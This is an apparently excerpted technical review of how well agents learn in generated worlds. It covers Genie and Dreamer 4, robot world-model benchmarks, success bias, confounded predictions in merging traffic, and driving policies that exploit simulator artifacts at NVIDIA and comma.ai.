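Hafner and colleagues used a scale where a model trained without any actions gets 0 and one trained with all of them gets 100. A model trained with 10 hours of actions scored 53 on PSNR, the measure of image similarity that Genie's developers also used, and one trained with 100 hours scored 85. On SSIM, which compares the structure of two images, the two models scored 75 and 100.

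They also withheld the actions from whole regions of the game. The model received actions only for the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans, and had to learn about the Nether and the End from video alone. The Nether, full of lava and red blocks, and the End, with its yellow blocks and black towers, look very different from the Overworld. The model still scored 76 on PSNR and 80 on SSIM there, so it had apparently learned what pressing a key does in general, not only in the Overworld.

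A world model for robots might not learn to simulate kitchens from ordinary video if motor commands were recorded in only one laboratory. A Minecraft player has the same body and controls in the Nether as in the Overworld, whereas most kitchen videos show human hands. The model could also predict most of each frame well but get the few pixels between a gripper and a cup wrong. That error would hardly affect either score but could ruin the policy.

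### What is public about robots

In an interview with heise online, Genie's researchers described robotics and disaster simulation, more than games, as its main purposes. So far, though, the published results on robots are much more limited than those on games.

Hafner and colleagues trained a version of the Dreamer 4 world model on robot recordings. A human operator could then steer the generated robot to pick up objects, flip over a bowl or move a towel, with physics that looked accurate. This tested the world model, but no robot policy learned from it.

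A more elaborate demonstration accompanied Genie 4. *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局* (喻, 2026) describes a simulated Apollo, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, playing checkers. In this experiment, Genie 4 followed captions written by Gemini 4 Argon. On its Genie 4 page, DeepMind calls this an exploration of "early applications" and reports neither a trained policy nor a test on a physical robot. It lists worlds where agents like SIMA learn new skills as a future application.

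The checkers robot is a debatable example of an agent acting in a generated world. A real policy sends a motor command, and the hand may miss the piece. Argon instead sends a caption describing the step, and if the caption describes a hand picking up a piece, Genie will probably generate that. The video can show that the plan's steps are in a silly order, but it is much less likely to show that the robot can't do one of them. The setup also has no reward, so it wouldn't make a policy better at checkers.

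DeepMind's robots work in the real world, but it isn't clear whether Genie contributed to that. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented a vision-language-action model that controls an entire humanoid. On request, the physical Apollo 2 walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on the bottom shelf. A smaller version of the model can adapt to a new two-armed robot, typically from fewer than 200 examples. The announcement doesn't mention practice in generated worlds, but it also gives few details of the training.

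*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version in November. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquid, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Its success rate was 30 to 100 percent higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in the order the line needed them, with a 96 percent success rate. DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts. If there were only 50, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86 percent.

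Even a precise figure from the factory would measure only how well the finished policy performs. To find out whether practice in a generated world contributed, DeepMind would have to train the same policy with and without it and run both on the brackets, as Hafner and colleagues did when they compared Dreamer 4 before and after its third stage. In their survey of video models, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between what a model's design supports and what an evaluation has demonstrated. Genie's design may well support training robots, but the demonstrations so far come from video games and from Genie's own worlds.

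Developers outside DeepMind have gone further by running policies trained in other learned simulators on real hardware. Comma.ai has put a driving policy into cars, and the WoVR project has tested policies on robot arms.

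## Which regularities of a generated world the agent absorbs

Training in a generated world reinforces true and false lessons alike, but an error changes the policy only if it consistently makes some actions earn more reward than they would in reality. If generated cups stick to a single finger, for example, the policy learns to use one finger. An error that adds the same amount to every action's reward cancels out, because an update like Dreamer 4's favors actions that turn out better than expected. An error that comes and goes at random, like the motorcyclist's helmet in Google's Genie 4 footage, mostly averages out over thousands of rollouts.

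### Contact, objects and unfamiliar scenes

Current video models are better at showing how a robot's arm moves than what it does to objects. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares six world models on the WorldSimProbe benchmark, run here on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. One part of the benchmark tests whether the generated arm follows large movements, and the models scored between 41.5 and 67.9. Another tests whether the arm and the object both behave properly when the arm pushes, pulls, rotates, shakes or drops something. Every model scored lowest on this part, between 22.4 and 37.1. The parts use different measures, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but it would be odd for all six models to score lowest on the same part by chance.

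WorldSimProbe also includes near misses, in which the arm never touches the object and the object should stay put. The six models tested, which do not include Genie, scored from 57.8 to 85.7 on these cases. A model that scores poorly moves objects that nothing has touched, and a policy trained in it could learn that waving a gripper near a cup is enough to move it.

The best model on both of these parts was PrimeSim, which Davies and colleagues trained on 30,110 hours of recordings from 22 kinds of robot. They also tested it on clothes folding, using a familiar two-armed robot in an unfamiliar setting with differently placed cameras. The generated arms followed their commands accurately, and simple cloth movements looked right. With more contact, the quality dropped and the cloth stopped matching the arms' movements. PSNR, a measure of image similarity, was 3.97 decibels lower than on familiar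 recordings, which corresponds to about two and a half times the squared error per pixel. Another 200 training steps on the new setting closed most of this gap, so the weakness came at least partly from a lack of suitable recordings.

Objects in a generated world also have to stay the same over time. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to check generated videos of a humanoid robot for objects that changed shape, size or material, and for unstable backgrounds. Happy Horse, the best of the four models in this pilot study, kept an object's shape in 90 percent of 30 clips. The rate was 47 percent for Wan2.1. For DreamDojo, a model built for robots, it was 37 percent in the larger version and 17 percent in the smaller one. With so few clips, a rate near 50 percent could easily be off by 15 points or more, but the gap between the best and worst models is much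 larger. Three of the four models scored highest on background stability, which matters least to a robot trying to grip something.

Errors like these occupy very little of the picture. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) studied a world model in two simple navigation environments and divided its hallucinations into states that no action could have produced, such as a wall dissolving, and states that a different action would have produced. The most suspicious fifth of the image patches contained about a third of the total error when the model predicted a single step, and over 80 percent in long rollouts. Image scores averaged over the whole frame can easily miss errors this concentrated.

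World models also generate less accurate images when objects and places are combined in unusual ways. For *GeniWorld*, Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 2,250 simulated robot episodes, all on a plain table, and tested them on 250 episodes with different backgrounds, objects and layouts. They measured the distance between generated and true images with FID, where lower is better. From plain tables to varied scenes, FID rose from 43 to 175 for the older model IRASim, from 9.6 to 21.7 for Ctrl-World, and from 5.6 to 13.1 for GeniWorld. In Ctrl-World's images, some objects unrelated to the task changed while the arm was working on something else.

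GeniWorld probably did better because of how it receives actions. Most models get a list of numbers for the arm's position and must predict both where the arm will appear and what it will do to the scene. Gu and colleagues calculate the arm's appearance from the robot's known geometry and give the model a rendered picture of it, so the model only has to predict the effect on everything else. When they replaced this picture with a drawn skeleton of the arm, the model often produced what they call contactless grasping, in which an object moves with a gripper that isn't touching it, much like the imaginary cup that jumped the last centimeter.

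### Actions that should fail

Most robot recordings show somebody succeeding. Operators repeat a botched demonstration and developers usually delete it, so a model trained on what remains has rarely, if ever, been shown a cup slipping out of a badly placed gripper. Yang and colleagues call the result optimism bias and define it as the probability that the model shows success when the same action would really fail. They suggest thinking of the prediction as a product:

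p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

The first factor contains what usually happens in such a scene, and in the recordings the robot usually picks up the cup. The second contains whatever the model has learned about this particular action. If the first factor is strong enough, the generated robot picks up the cup even when the commanded grip is much too weak.

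To test for this, Yang and colleagues took successful actions and spoiled them, for instance by loosening the grip, releasing early, tilting the wrist or overshooting the object. They found the bias across the 12 model configurations they evaluated. The size of the bias is harder to tell from their pilot study, which gives two different rates for Happy Horse, 35.7 and 62.1 percent.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, provide a better measurement because they ran the spoiled actions, some of which still succeed, and recorded which ones failed. They tested Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images and a value, a number for how well the attempt will turn out. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the released model gave a value above 0.5 to 79 percent of the 484 actions that failed, but to only about 70 percent of those that succeeded. Given one success and one failure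 picked at random, the model would rank the success higher 49.7 percent of the time, about the same as chance.

Xu and colleagues use the term "failure insensitivity" for a model's difficulty telling good actions from bad ones, which describes this problem better than "optimism" does. On another LIBERO group, the same model rated only 2.5 percent of the failures above 0.5, but it also rated 99.7 percent of the successes at 0.5 or below. The tasks in that group are long, and the training values shrink with the number of steps left before success, which may explain the low predictions. The model was about equally bad at telling good actions from bad ones in both groups. Failure insensitivity is more useful to measure than optimism because a policy improves by comparing actions.

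They also tested generated images, using a task in which a physical robot arm had to pick up a cup and place it. They paired successful and failed attempts that began from the same start, then checked whether the image predicted for the failing action was closer to the recorded success or to the recorded failure. After further training on successful demonstrations alone, the Ctrl-World model's prediction was closer to the success for 27 of 30 failing actions. When the training also included executed failures, this fell to 10 of 30 for one copy of the model and 12 of 30 for another.

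The kind of failure used in training strongly affected how well the model separated successes from failures. With the number of failures held equal, spoiled versions of successful demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values of successes and failures, while fresh failures by a robot policy produced a gap of only 0.014. A spoiled version starts from the same scene as a success, so only the action can explain the different outcome. With unrelated failures, the model can link the outcome to something else in the picture. However, the repair also raised the share of successes that the model rated as failures from 31 to 38 percent on the first LIBERO group. In a separate set of kitchen tasks, brief training on spoiled grasps reduced the number of times the robot opened a drawer from 28 to 17 out of 30 attempts.

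A policy that practices in a world like this is likely to become careless. In the earlier example of the robot arm with γ = 0.99, a careful 30-step approach to the cup was worth 0.67 and a 10-step snatch 0.45. Now suppose the generated world displays 80 percent of failed attempts as successes. Snatching appears to work 90 percent of the time instead of 50, and the careful approach 98 percent instead of 90:

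- snatching: 0.90 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81
- careful approach: 0.98 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.72

Training now favors snatching, even though the same discount factor favored care in an accurate world. The order reverses once the generated world leaves out more than about 56 percent of failures. The bias removes most of the penalty for being sloppy but leaves the penalty for being slow, so a designer who chose a high discount factor to encourage care would still get an arm that snatches. These numbers are invented, and the step from a biased prediction to a snatching policy is an inference, though it doesn't require unusual assumptions.

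### What people chose and what an agent forces

A recording shows what happened after someone chose an action for some reason. If the camera doesn't capture that reason, a world model can predict every recording well and still be wrong about what would happen if an agent took the same action.

Suppose a car wants to merge into a busy lane. The driver behind the gap will yield half the time, and has made up his mind before the merge begins. The person in the merging car can tell, perhaps from a nod or a wave, but the recording doesn't show it. People merge in 90 percent of the cases in which the other driver is going to yield and in 10 percent of the cases in which he isn't. Out of 1,000 recorded encounters, then, 450 contain a merge in front of a driver who yields and 50 contain a merge in front of one who doesn't. A model trained on them learns

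p(yield | merge) = 450 / (450 + 50) = 0.9

An agent that can't see the nod and merges anyway will meet a yielding driver only half the time:

p(yield | do(merge)) = 0.5

The do(·) notation, from the theory of causality, means that something sets the action from outside, regardless of the reasons that would normally lead to it. The distribution p(o | a) describes what to expect after seeing somebody take action a, while p(o | do(a)) describes what to expect after making a happen. A learned world model is trained on p(o | a), but an agent that acts in it needs p(o | do(a)).

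The difference is large enough to reverse what the agent should do. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for merging in front of a driver who yields, −4 for cutting off a driver who doesn't, and 0 for waiting. In the generated world, the expected reward for merging is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so training makes the agent merge more often. On a real road it is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5, so waiting is better. Merging has a positive expected reward in the generated world for any penalty below 9, but on the road only for a penalty below 1.

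The problem can get worse over several frames. If the person decides twice to keep going, with the same 90 and 10 percent chances each time, the model's probability that the other driver is yielding rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or almost 99 percent. Once the model has drawn a frame in which the other driver slows down, that frame becomes part of the history and he will probably continue to slow down, so to the agent, pushing in appears to make other drivers give way.

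An agent that practices in the generated world could become an assertive driver, although none of the people in the recordings drove assertively, and they mostly merged when somebody had let them in. That the agent would learn this is an inference, because the studies discussed here examine predictions and do not train a driving policy on them. A real driver may also brake for a car that forces its way in, which would make the true figure higher than 0.5, but the recordings contain little evidence of such braking.

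Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, work through an even simpler case. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A sequence model learns from records that show which box was opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. In these records, the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random, it predicts the prize with probability 1, when the correct probability is 1/2. It has treated its own guess as evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. The hidden location of the prize is a confounder because it influences both the expert's choice and the outcome.

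Their main concern is a model that generates its own actions, which they distinguish from confounding in observational data. A generated world in which a separate policy supplies the merge is arguably closer to confounding, but a hidden cause produces the wrong probability in both cases. They explain that the problem disappears if the model observes where the prize is, because conditioning on the action and forcing it then lead to the same prediction. Observations often reveal the hidden cause indirectly. If the camera shows that the other driver has already started to slow down, the model can learn to rely on that, and the merge adds no false evidence. Better cameras and longer memory therefore help, but neither can reveal a decision that has not yet affected anything visible.

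Robots at a kitchen table face less of this problem than cars do, because a cup has no intentions, but they still face some of it. An operator who can feel that a cup is full will lift it slowly, and the camera may not show the water. The cups lifted fast in the recordings are then the empty ones, so a model could learn that lifting fast never spills anything.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, measured a similar gap in a simulation of two cars heading toward the same point. Both cars start 15 meters from it, the human's at 8 meters per second and the robot's at 5. The robot would normally let the human go first, but in this test it accelerates hard. Tang and colleagues calculated the prediction conditioned on this plan, then simulated the plan 10,000 times. The conditional prediction was that the human always yields and the cars never collide. In the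 simulation, the human sometimes doesn't yield, and when he does, he starts braking much later than predicted.

Unlike Genie and similar models, their predictor receives the robot's whole future path at once, which is equivalent to assuming that the human knows the plan in advance. A world model that generates one frame at a time, using only past actions, avoids this mistake. It can still make the merging mistake, since the hidden decision came before the merge.

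Tang and colleagues also noticed that ordinary testing makes the problem worse. Because the recorded drivers reacted to one another, a model that learned p(o | a) will always score better on held-out recordings than one that learned p(o | do(a)). In the merging example, 0.9 is the right answer for every recording in the test set. A developer who picks the world model with the lowest prediction error therefore picks the wrong one in this respect.

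Researchers working on safety-critical systems increasingly question whether world models correctly predict the effects of interventions. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that giving a model the action as an input does not by itself establish how the world would respond to an action nobody chose. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026), a review of traffic simulation, lists validity under intervention among the requirements that earlier surveys had not fully addressed.

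### Whether gaps in the recordings explain the errors

World models may go wrong where they have few recordings, which would explain most of the physical mistakes and much of the success bias. Hansen and Wang (2026) make the most thorough case for this explanation in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*.

Hansen and Wang built a dataset called MMBench2 so that they could completely control a world model's training data and check the model against the real environments. It contains 65,600 recordings, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks that include walking, moving objects, solving mazes and playing Atari games. Every recording includes its actions and rewards, and every task's simulator is available to run. The behavior is deliberately varied. Some recordings show expert policies, some show people playing, and others show random actions, no actions at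 all, or experts whose commands the researchers had reversed, weakened or dropped. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks, largely following the design of Dreamer 4, and kept the other 10 for later.

They describe three kinds of hallucination, each of which arises at a different stage of the model:

- In a perceptual hallucination, the tokenizer, which compresses each frame, already gets the scene wrong before anything has moved. Given a new maze, it may put the agent and goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
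- In an action-marginalized hallucination, the model more or less ignores the action and generates an average future. To find these, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions between recordings and check whether the predictions get any worse.
- In a scene-diverging hallucination, the rollout reaches an event that can't happen, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Perceptual errors, ignored actions and diverging scenes each have a warning signal that works without knowing the true outcome. For perceptual errors, the signal is how much the predicted frame changes when it is turned into a picture and compressed again. For ignored actions, it is how much the model's estimate of the finished frame shifts as the model removes noise step by step. For diverging scenes, it is how much several versions of the next frame, generated from different random noise, disagree. All three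 signals rise when a lot is moving, so each is divided by the usual amount of motion in the task.

On about 9,000 held-out clips, each signal had a correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value with the actual error of the rollout. Hansen and Wang measured how well the signals identify tasks on which the model ignores actions, using the same ranking score as Xu and colleagues, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signals scored between 0.87 and 0.89. For scenes that diverge, they scored 0.92 to 0.94, but the amount of motion alone scored 0.93, so a developer could find most of the diverging tasks by looking for those with the most motion. Alrasheed and colleagues reached up to 0.80 with a different detector that also identifies which patches are wrong.

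Several findings support the argument that coverage is the cause. On maps of where the agent or object had been in the recordings, the warning signal was highest around the edges, where the recordings seldom reached. The 20 tasks with the most frames made up 26 percent of the training data, and the 20 with the fewest made up only 0.7 percent. When Hansen and Wang continued training on the same recordings but drew equally from every task, all three warning signals fell and rollout accuracy improved by 0.88 decibels. The model also became more responsive to actions. This is good evidence because the improvement required changing only the mix of recordings, not the model's design.

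Some of their other results fit the coverage explanation less well. If coverage fully explained the errors, a direct measure of it should predict them very well. The distance to the nearest training examples scored 0.81 for ignored actions and 0.73 for diverging scenes, clearly below the warning signals. The number of frames recorded for a task scored 0.60 and 0.53, little better than guessing. Coverage is hard to measure in images, so these results don't refute the explanation, but they suggest that some situations are harder to predict than others, however many recordings there are.

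The most practical result concerns the 10 tasks that the model had never trained on. Hansen and Wang collected 50 new recordings for each task and trained the model a little further on them, varying only who or what controlled the agent in the recordings. "Real" recordings come from the original simulator, not a physical robot. They then used the model for planning and scored the agent's performance on a scale where the maximum is 1 and random actions scored 0.118.

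| Source of the 50 recordings per task | Match between rebuilt and true frames (PSNR, dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before further training) | 17.2 | 0.276 |
| No actions | 34.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen for a high warning signal | 36.1 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 35.9 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 37.9 | 0.390 |

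Hansen and Wang emphasize the fourth row. Their system searched for action sequences where the model's own estimate of its prediction error was high, carried them out and recorded what really happened. With 50 such recordings per task, it got about 90 percent of the score that expert or human recordings gave, without needing anyone who could do the task. But each score comes from only three attempts per task, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

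In the rows for no actions and random actions, the recordings doubled the image score but left the agent worse at planning than before. A model trained only on recordings of a robot doing nothing can render the robot well but can't predict what happens when it moves. An agent absorbs the consequences of actions from the model, and image quality is a poor guide to whether the model predicts them correctly.

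It is uncertain how far any of this applies to Genie or to robots. Hansen and Wang acknowledge that their model is small and that they tested it only on simulated tasks, with no sensor noise and little hidden from the camera. Those conditions also exclude most of the confounding in the merging example. Another million recordings of ordinary merges would cover that situation well, but the model would still predict yielding at 0.9. Hansen and Wang's warning signals would probably stay low too, because the scene would be familiar from training.

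Recordings in which the merge didn't depend on the nod would correct the figure. MMBench2 contains many recordings of roughly this kind, because the researchers scrambled the experts' commands without regard to the experts' intentions, much as Xu and colleagues spoiled successful grasps. Scrambling commands does no damage in a simulator, and with a physical robot it breaks some cups. On a public road, it would mean pulling out at random in front of people who have not agreed to take part.

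## Image artifacts that a policy uses as cues

A simulator can mislead an agent even when it models other drivers' behavior correctly, if its images contain a trace of the correct action. A policy that relies on this trace scores well in the simulator but fails on the road, where camera images don't contain it. Such a trace is a shortcut cue, an artifact or accidental correlation that the policy uses instead of the feature its designers intended. The best-documented early case comes from self-driving cars and did not involve a learned world model.

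### How PilotNet followed the distortion

PilotNet is a neural network that takes images from a car's front camera and outputs the path the car should follow. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) report that their best version steered for an average of about 500 kilometers on highways before a human had to take over.

Recordings of competent driving show a car near the middle of its lane, so they contain few examples of how to return there. The NVIDIA team created these examples by warping recorded images so the car seemed to have shifted sideways or turned, then pairing each image with a path back. The warp treats the world as flat. It does not change anything above the horizon, and it skews everything else in proportion to its distance below the horizon. This works for the road surface, but it distorts a utility pole whose base is below the horizon,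 and larger shifts distort it more.

The team used the same warp for testing. Its Augmented Resimulator replays a recorded drive but lets the network steer. At each step, it warps the closest recorded frame to show the view from the simulated car's position. A failure occurs when a wheel touches the edge of the lane, and the main score is the average distance between failures. At first, this score predicted well how each new version would drive on real roads.

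In mid-2019, the score kept rising while the driving on real roads became less stable. A clue came from lane-change recordings included in the tests by accident. Networks trained only to stay in their lane changed lanes perfectly on these recordings, although nothing on the road indicated that they should. The human driver had changed lanes, and the images are undistorted only along the human's path. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that the networks were following the human's path by choosing whichever path minimized the distortion. The effect appeared even with synthetic images of a flat world, where there were no poles to distort, so the networks could apparently use pixel-level traces that people can't see.

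The training labels probably explain why a network would rely on the distortion instead of the lane lines. At that time, the correct path in training was the one the human had driven, and the human typically strayed from the center of the lane by about 20 centimeters. A network that steered by the lane lines would be wrong by about that much, because it couldn't tell from them where in the lane the driver had been. From the distortion, it could infer the distance to the driver's path almost exactly.

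The developers added to the problem by keeping whichever changes to the network and the data raised the simulator score, a process Bojarski and colleagues compare to gradient descent carried out by hand. Even if training had produced only a slight reliance on the distortion, this selection would have increased it.

To measure the effect, the team drove the same stretch of the Garden State Parkway in New Jersey twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right edge of the same lane. They then had the network drive in a simulation built from each recording. A network that uses the road should take the middle of the lane both times. The score is

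MAPA = ½ · | (y_L − ȳ)/y_HL + (y_R − ȳ)/y_HR | × 100%

MAPA stands for "model affinity to perturbation artifacts". Here y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane center in the two simulations, with left as positive, ȳ is their average, and y_HL and y_HR are the human's distances. If the human drives 1 meter to the left and then 1 meter to the right, and the network moves half a meter in the same direction each time, the score is 50 percent. A network that always drives 30 centimeters too far left scores 0, because subtracting ȳ removes any constant bias. A low score therefore rules out this cue but doesn't show that the network drives well.

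Networks trained on human paths often scored above 50 percent. Scores fell below 5 percent when the team changed the label from the human's path to the center of the lane, which people marked by hand. The new networks also drove very well on real roads. The warped images were still distorted, but the distortion now indicated a position that was wrong by however far the driver had strayed from the center, while the lane lines indicated the right one.

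### Two simulators at comma.ai

Comma.ai makes openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that runs on a windshield-mounted camera device and works through the car's own steering, throttle and brake controls (汽车商业评论, *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查*, 2026). Comma.ai's paper *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) compares driving policies trained in two kinds of simulator, one that warps recorded images and one that generates images with a learned world model.

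comma.ai's warping simulator is more refined than NVIDIA's. It estimates the depth of every pixel, places the pixels in 3D space, redraws the scene from the car's new position and fills in whatever the original camera couldn't see. A companion blog post of the same name (2025) lists its remaining flaws. Depth estimates are inaccurate, the filled-in areas are guesses, and reflections and headlights look wrong at night. Other cars also move as recorded, even if the policy swerves toward them. To limit these errors, comma.ai typically keeps the simulated car within 4 meters of its recorded position.

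Like PilotNet's leaning poles, some of these artifacts vary with the difference between the simulated position and the recorded one, so a policy can use them to predict which way to steer. Images from a real road don't contain these artifacts, so a policy that relied on them would steer as if the car were already on the right path and let it drift.

The learned world model doesn't have to warp recorded frames, but it must supply the correct action as well as the images. Goff and colleagues added a plan head, an output trained on the paths of human drivers to predict the path the car should take. Given only past frames, the plan head never predicts a path back to the center, because a human who is slightly off center on a straight road will probably just drive on.

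Comma.ai's solution, called future anchoring, is to give the world model some goal frames as well, taken from a later point in the same recording. If the recording shows the car in the middle of the lane a few seconds later, a plan that starts half a meter to the left has to lead back. In a demonstration of this case in the companion post, comma.ai contrasts an anchored model that recovers with one that has no goal frames. In symbols, the training signal is

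aₜ* = g(hₜ, f)

where hₜ is the history of frames up to now, f is the goal frames and g is the plan head. The policy drives in the generated world and learns to match aₜ* at every step, using only hₜ, since a real car has no frames from the future. There is no reward, so this is imitation of a teacher that knows where the car will end up. It differs from ordinary imitation because the policy's own mistakes determine which situations it gets lessons in.

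This arrangement removes the warp but makes another leak possible. The correct action depends on f, which the world model also uses to generate the images. If the images contain any trace of f before a real camera could have recorded it, a policy that detects the trace will match aₜ* more closely. Goff and colleagues demonstrate the leak in the warping simulator but not this one, which is inferred from the design.

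### Limiting what the policy can read

Removing every artifact from the images is difficult, so Goff and colleagues restrict what the policy can learn from them. One part of the policy turns camera images into a list of numbers, called features, and another part turns the features into a driving plan. They create an information bottleneck between the two parts by adding random noise to the features, which lets through at most about 700 bits of information.

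The limit follows from a standard result of information theory. A channel that carries one number with Gaussian noise added can transmit at most

C = ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits

per use, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise. With an SNR of 3, this gives ½ log₂ 4, which is exactly one bit, so 700 such channels carry 700 bits. With an SNR of 1, each carries half a bit, and the same total takes 1,400 channels. An uncompressed color image of only 128 by 256 pixels takes up 786,432 bits, so the features can describe very little of what the camera records.

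But 700 bits is far more than the shortcut needs. Fewer than seven bits can encode the simulated car's position to the nearest 10 centimeters, up to 4 meters left or right of its recorded position. A bottleneck therefore excludes this information only if training makes other information more useful to encode. When comma.ai introduced an earlier version of the method in 2021, it first trained the image network on ordinary, unwarped recordings, where information about warping is useless. It then froze that network and trained only the rest of the policy in the simulator. Without the limit on information, the features still contained information about the warp, even though their training didn't require it.

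A narrower bottleneck gives more protection against artifacts but also discards more information about the road. The release notes in *github commaai/openpilot v0.9.0* (2022) say that a tenfold increase to about 700 bits made the driving model "dramatically more accurate". The earlier limit of around 70 bits had evidently excluded much more than artifacts, though the release also introduced a new warping simulator, which may explain part of the improvement. comma.ai's announcement *openpilot 0.11* (2026) describes the general problem more clearly. It says that every attempt to improve the policy brought a risk of cheating, which limited the improvements the developers could make.

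### Driving compared with predicting

Goff and colleagues tested three policies: one trained only to imitate recordings, one trained in the warping simulator and one trained in the learned world model. Each had to drive, so its steering determined what it observed next.

| Policy trained on | Lane-centering tests passed | Lane changes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
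| Warping simulator | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Learned world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

Goff and colleagues compared three policies' predictions with what human drivers had done in recorded data. The policy trained only on recordings had the lowest error, but it was by far the worst at driving. Each recorded frame follows from the human's driving, whatever the policy predicts, so the comparison doesn't penalize a policy that can't recover from its own mistakes.

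The difference between 20 and 19 lane changes is too small to be meaningful. The perfect lane-centering scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because a policy that fails one test in ten would still pass all 24 about 8 percent of the time. The results show that policies can learn recovery in both simulators, but not that the learned simulator is better.

Goff and colleagues also report data on use by 500 drivers. The data are evidence that the policy did not depend on warping artifacts. Real roads have none, so a policy that depended on them would have drifted, and its users would have noticed. The data are weaker evidence about safety, because drivers decide when to switch the system on and have to be ready to take over.

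In September 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of openpilot after five crashes that killed three people and injured 11, as Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices. The cars may not have reacted properly to stopped, slow or merging vehicles ahead, but 汽车商业评论 cautions that a device can be switched on without openpilot controlling the car. Some of the crashes, including at least one of the fatal ones, may involve versions of openpilot modified by other people, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). At least as of August 2025, openpilot's standard mode also controlled speed with a conventional method for following the car ahead. So far, the crashes are therefore poor evidence for or against training in a world model.

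### Two flaws in the generated road

Goff and colleagues show two errors in the learned simulator that could affect what a policy learns. When they command the simulated car to move sideways, the generated images show only part of the movement. In one rollout, a traffic light turns green because the goal frames require it.

What a policy would learn from the incomplete movement depends on how the plan head locates the car. Suppose, as an invented example, that the command is to move 50 centimeters to the left and the images show a move of 35. If the plan head works from the images, it plans a return of 35 centimeters, which is correct for what the policy observes, though the policy practices smaller recoveries than its developers intended. If the plan head instead works from the commanded position, it plans a return of 50 centimeters, and the policy learns to make corrections about 40 percent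 too large. On a real road, such a policy would tend to overshoot and might weave, although Goff and colleagues don't report weaving. Later in 2025, comma.ai removed the position inputs from its world model, partly because generated images might not match the requested positions.

The traffic light artifact is harder to fix because it follows from the purpose of future anchoring. If the goal frames show the car on the far side of an intersection, the world model has to get it there, and the most natural way is to generate a green light. The timing of a real light doesn't depend on where a particular car will be a few seconds later.

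This need not mislead a policy that drives just as the recorded human did. In many recordings, the driver waits at a red light. The goal frames then show a waiting car, the light can stay red, and the policy learns to stop. The risk comes when the policy departs from the recording. Suppose the human slowed down and reached the line after six seconds, just as the light changed, while the policy keeps its speed and gets there after four. The goal frames still show the car beyond the intersection. The plan head may correctly recommend braking, but the world model may also turn the light green two seconds early, making it correct to drive on. If that happened often, a policy could learn that red lights change as it approaches and brake too late at those that don't.

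This is also an inference, and nobody has reported an openpilot version that does it. In the merge, the other driver's hidden decision accounted for both the action and the outcome. Here the hidden cause of both is a goal frame that the developers added.

### What later releases changed

Comma.ai introduced the new training method in stages. In *openpilot 0.10* (2025), the world model supplied the correct plans, but the training images still came from the warping simulator. The developers first passed these images through the world model's compressor to check that the policy could cope with the lost detail, and found that losing this detail did no harm.

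*openpilot 0.10.3* changed the random disturbances that push the simulated car off course during training so that each rollout starts from an undisturbed state. The learned simulator requires this, whereas the warping simulator could start with the car already off course.

Version 0.11, which *comma.ai openpilot* dates to March 17, 2026, was the first release with a driving policy trained on both images and plans from the world model. By then, the world model had 2 billion parameters and had trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. It also used classifier-free guidance, the technique Genie 2 uses to strengthen the effect of a player's actions. According to the announcement, this made the generated car follow commanded movements much more closely, which should reduce the first flaw. The second flaw may remain, because the model still receives one second of future frames.

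The clearest benefit in that release was that the new policy chose its speed more reliably, which has little to do with shortcut cues. The warping simulator could only simulate small changes in speed, so earlier policies had few chances to practice speeding up or slowing down to a sensible highway speed. The new policy could practice this in the learned simulator.

*openpilot 0.11* also claims that a policy smaller than its simulator "won't cheat", based on the "big world hypothesis" that an agent is always much smaller than the world it has to deal with. A small policy can't memorize a 2-billion-parameter simulator, but it can cheat without doing so. PilotNet's networks only had to detect the warp, without modeling it, and a very small network could recover a position that fits in seven bits. A better reason for optimism is that a learned simulator doesn't automatically produce a distortion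 that grows with every centimeter off the path, and comma.ai finds that its images improve with more data and computation. The announcement reports no test of whether the new policy uses artifacts.

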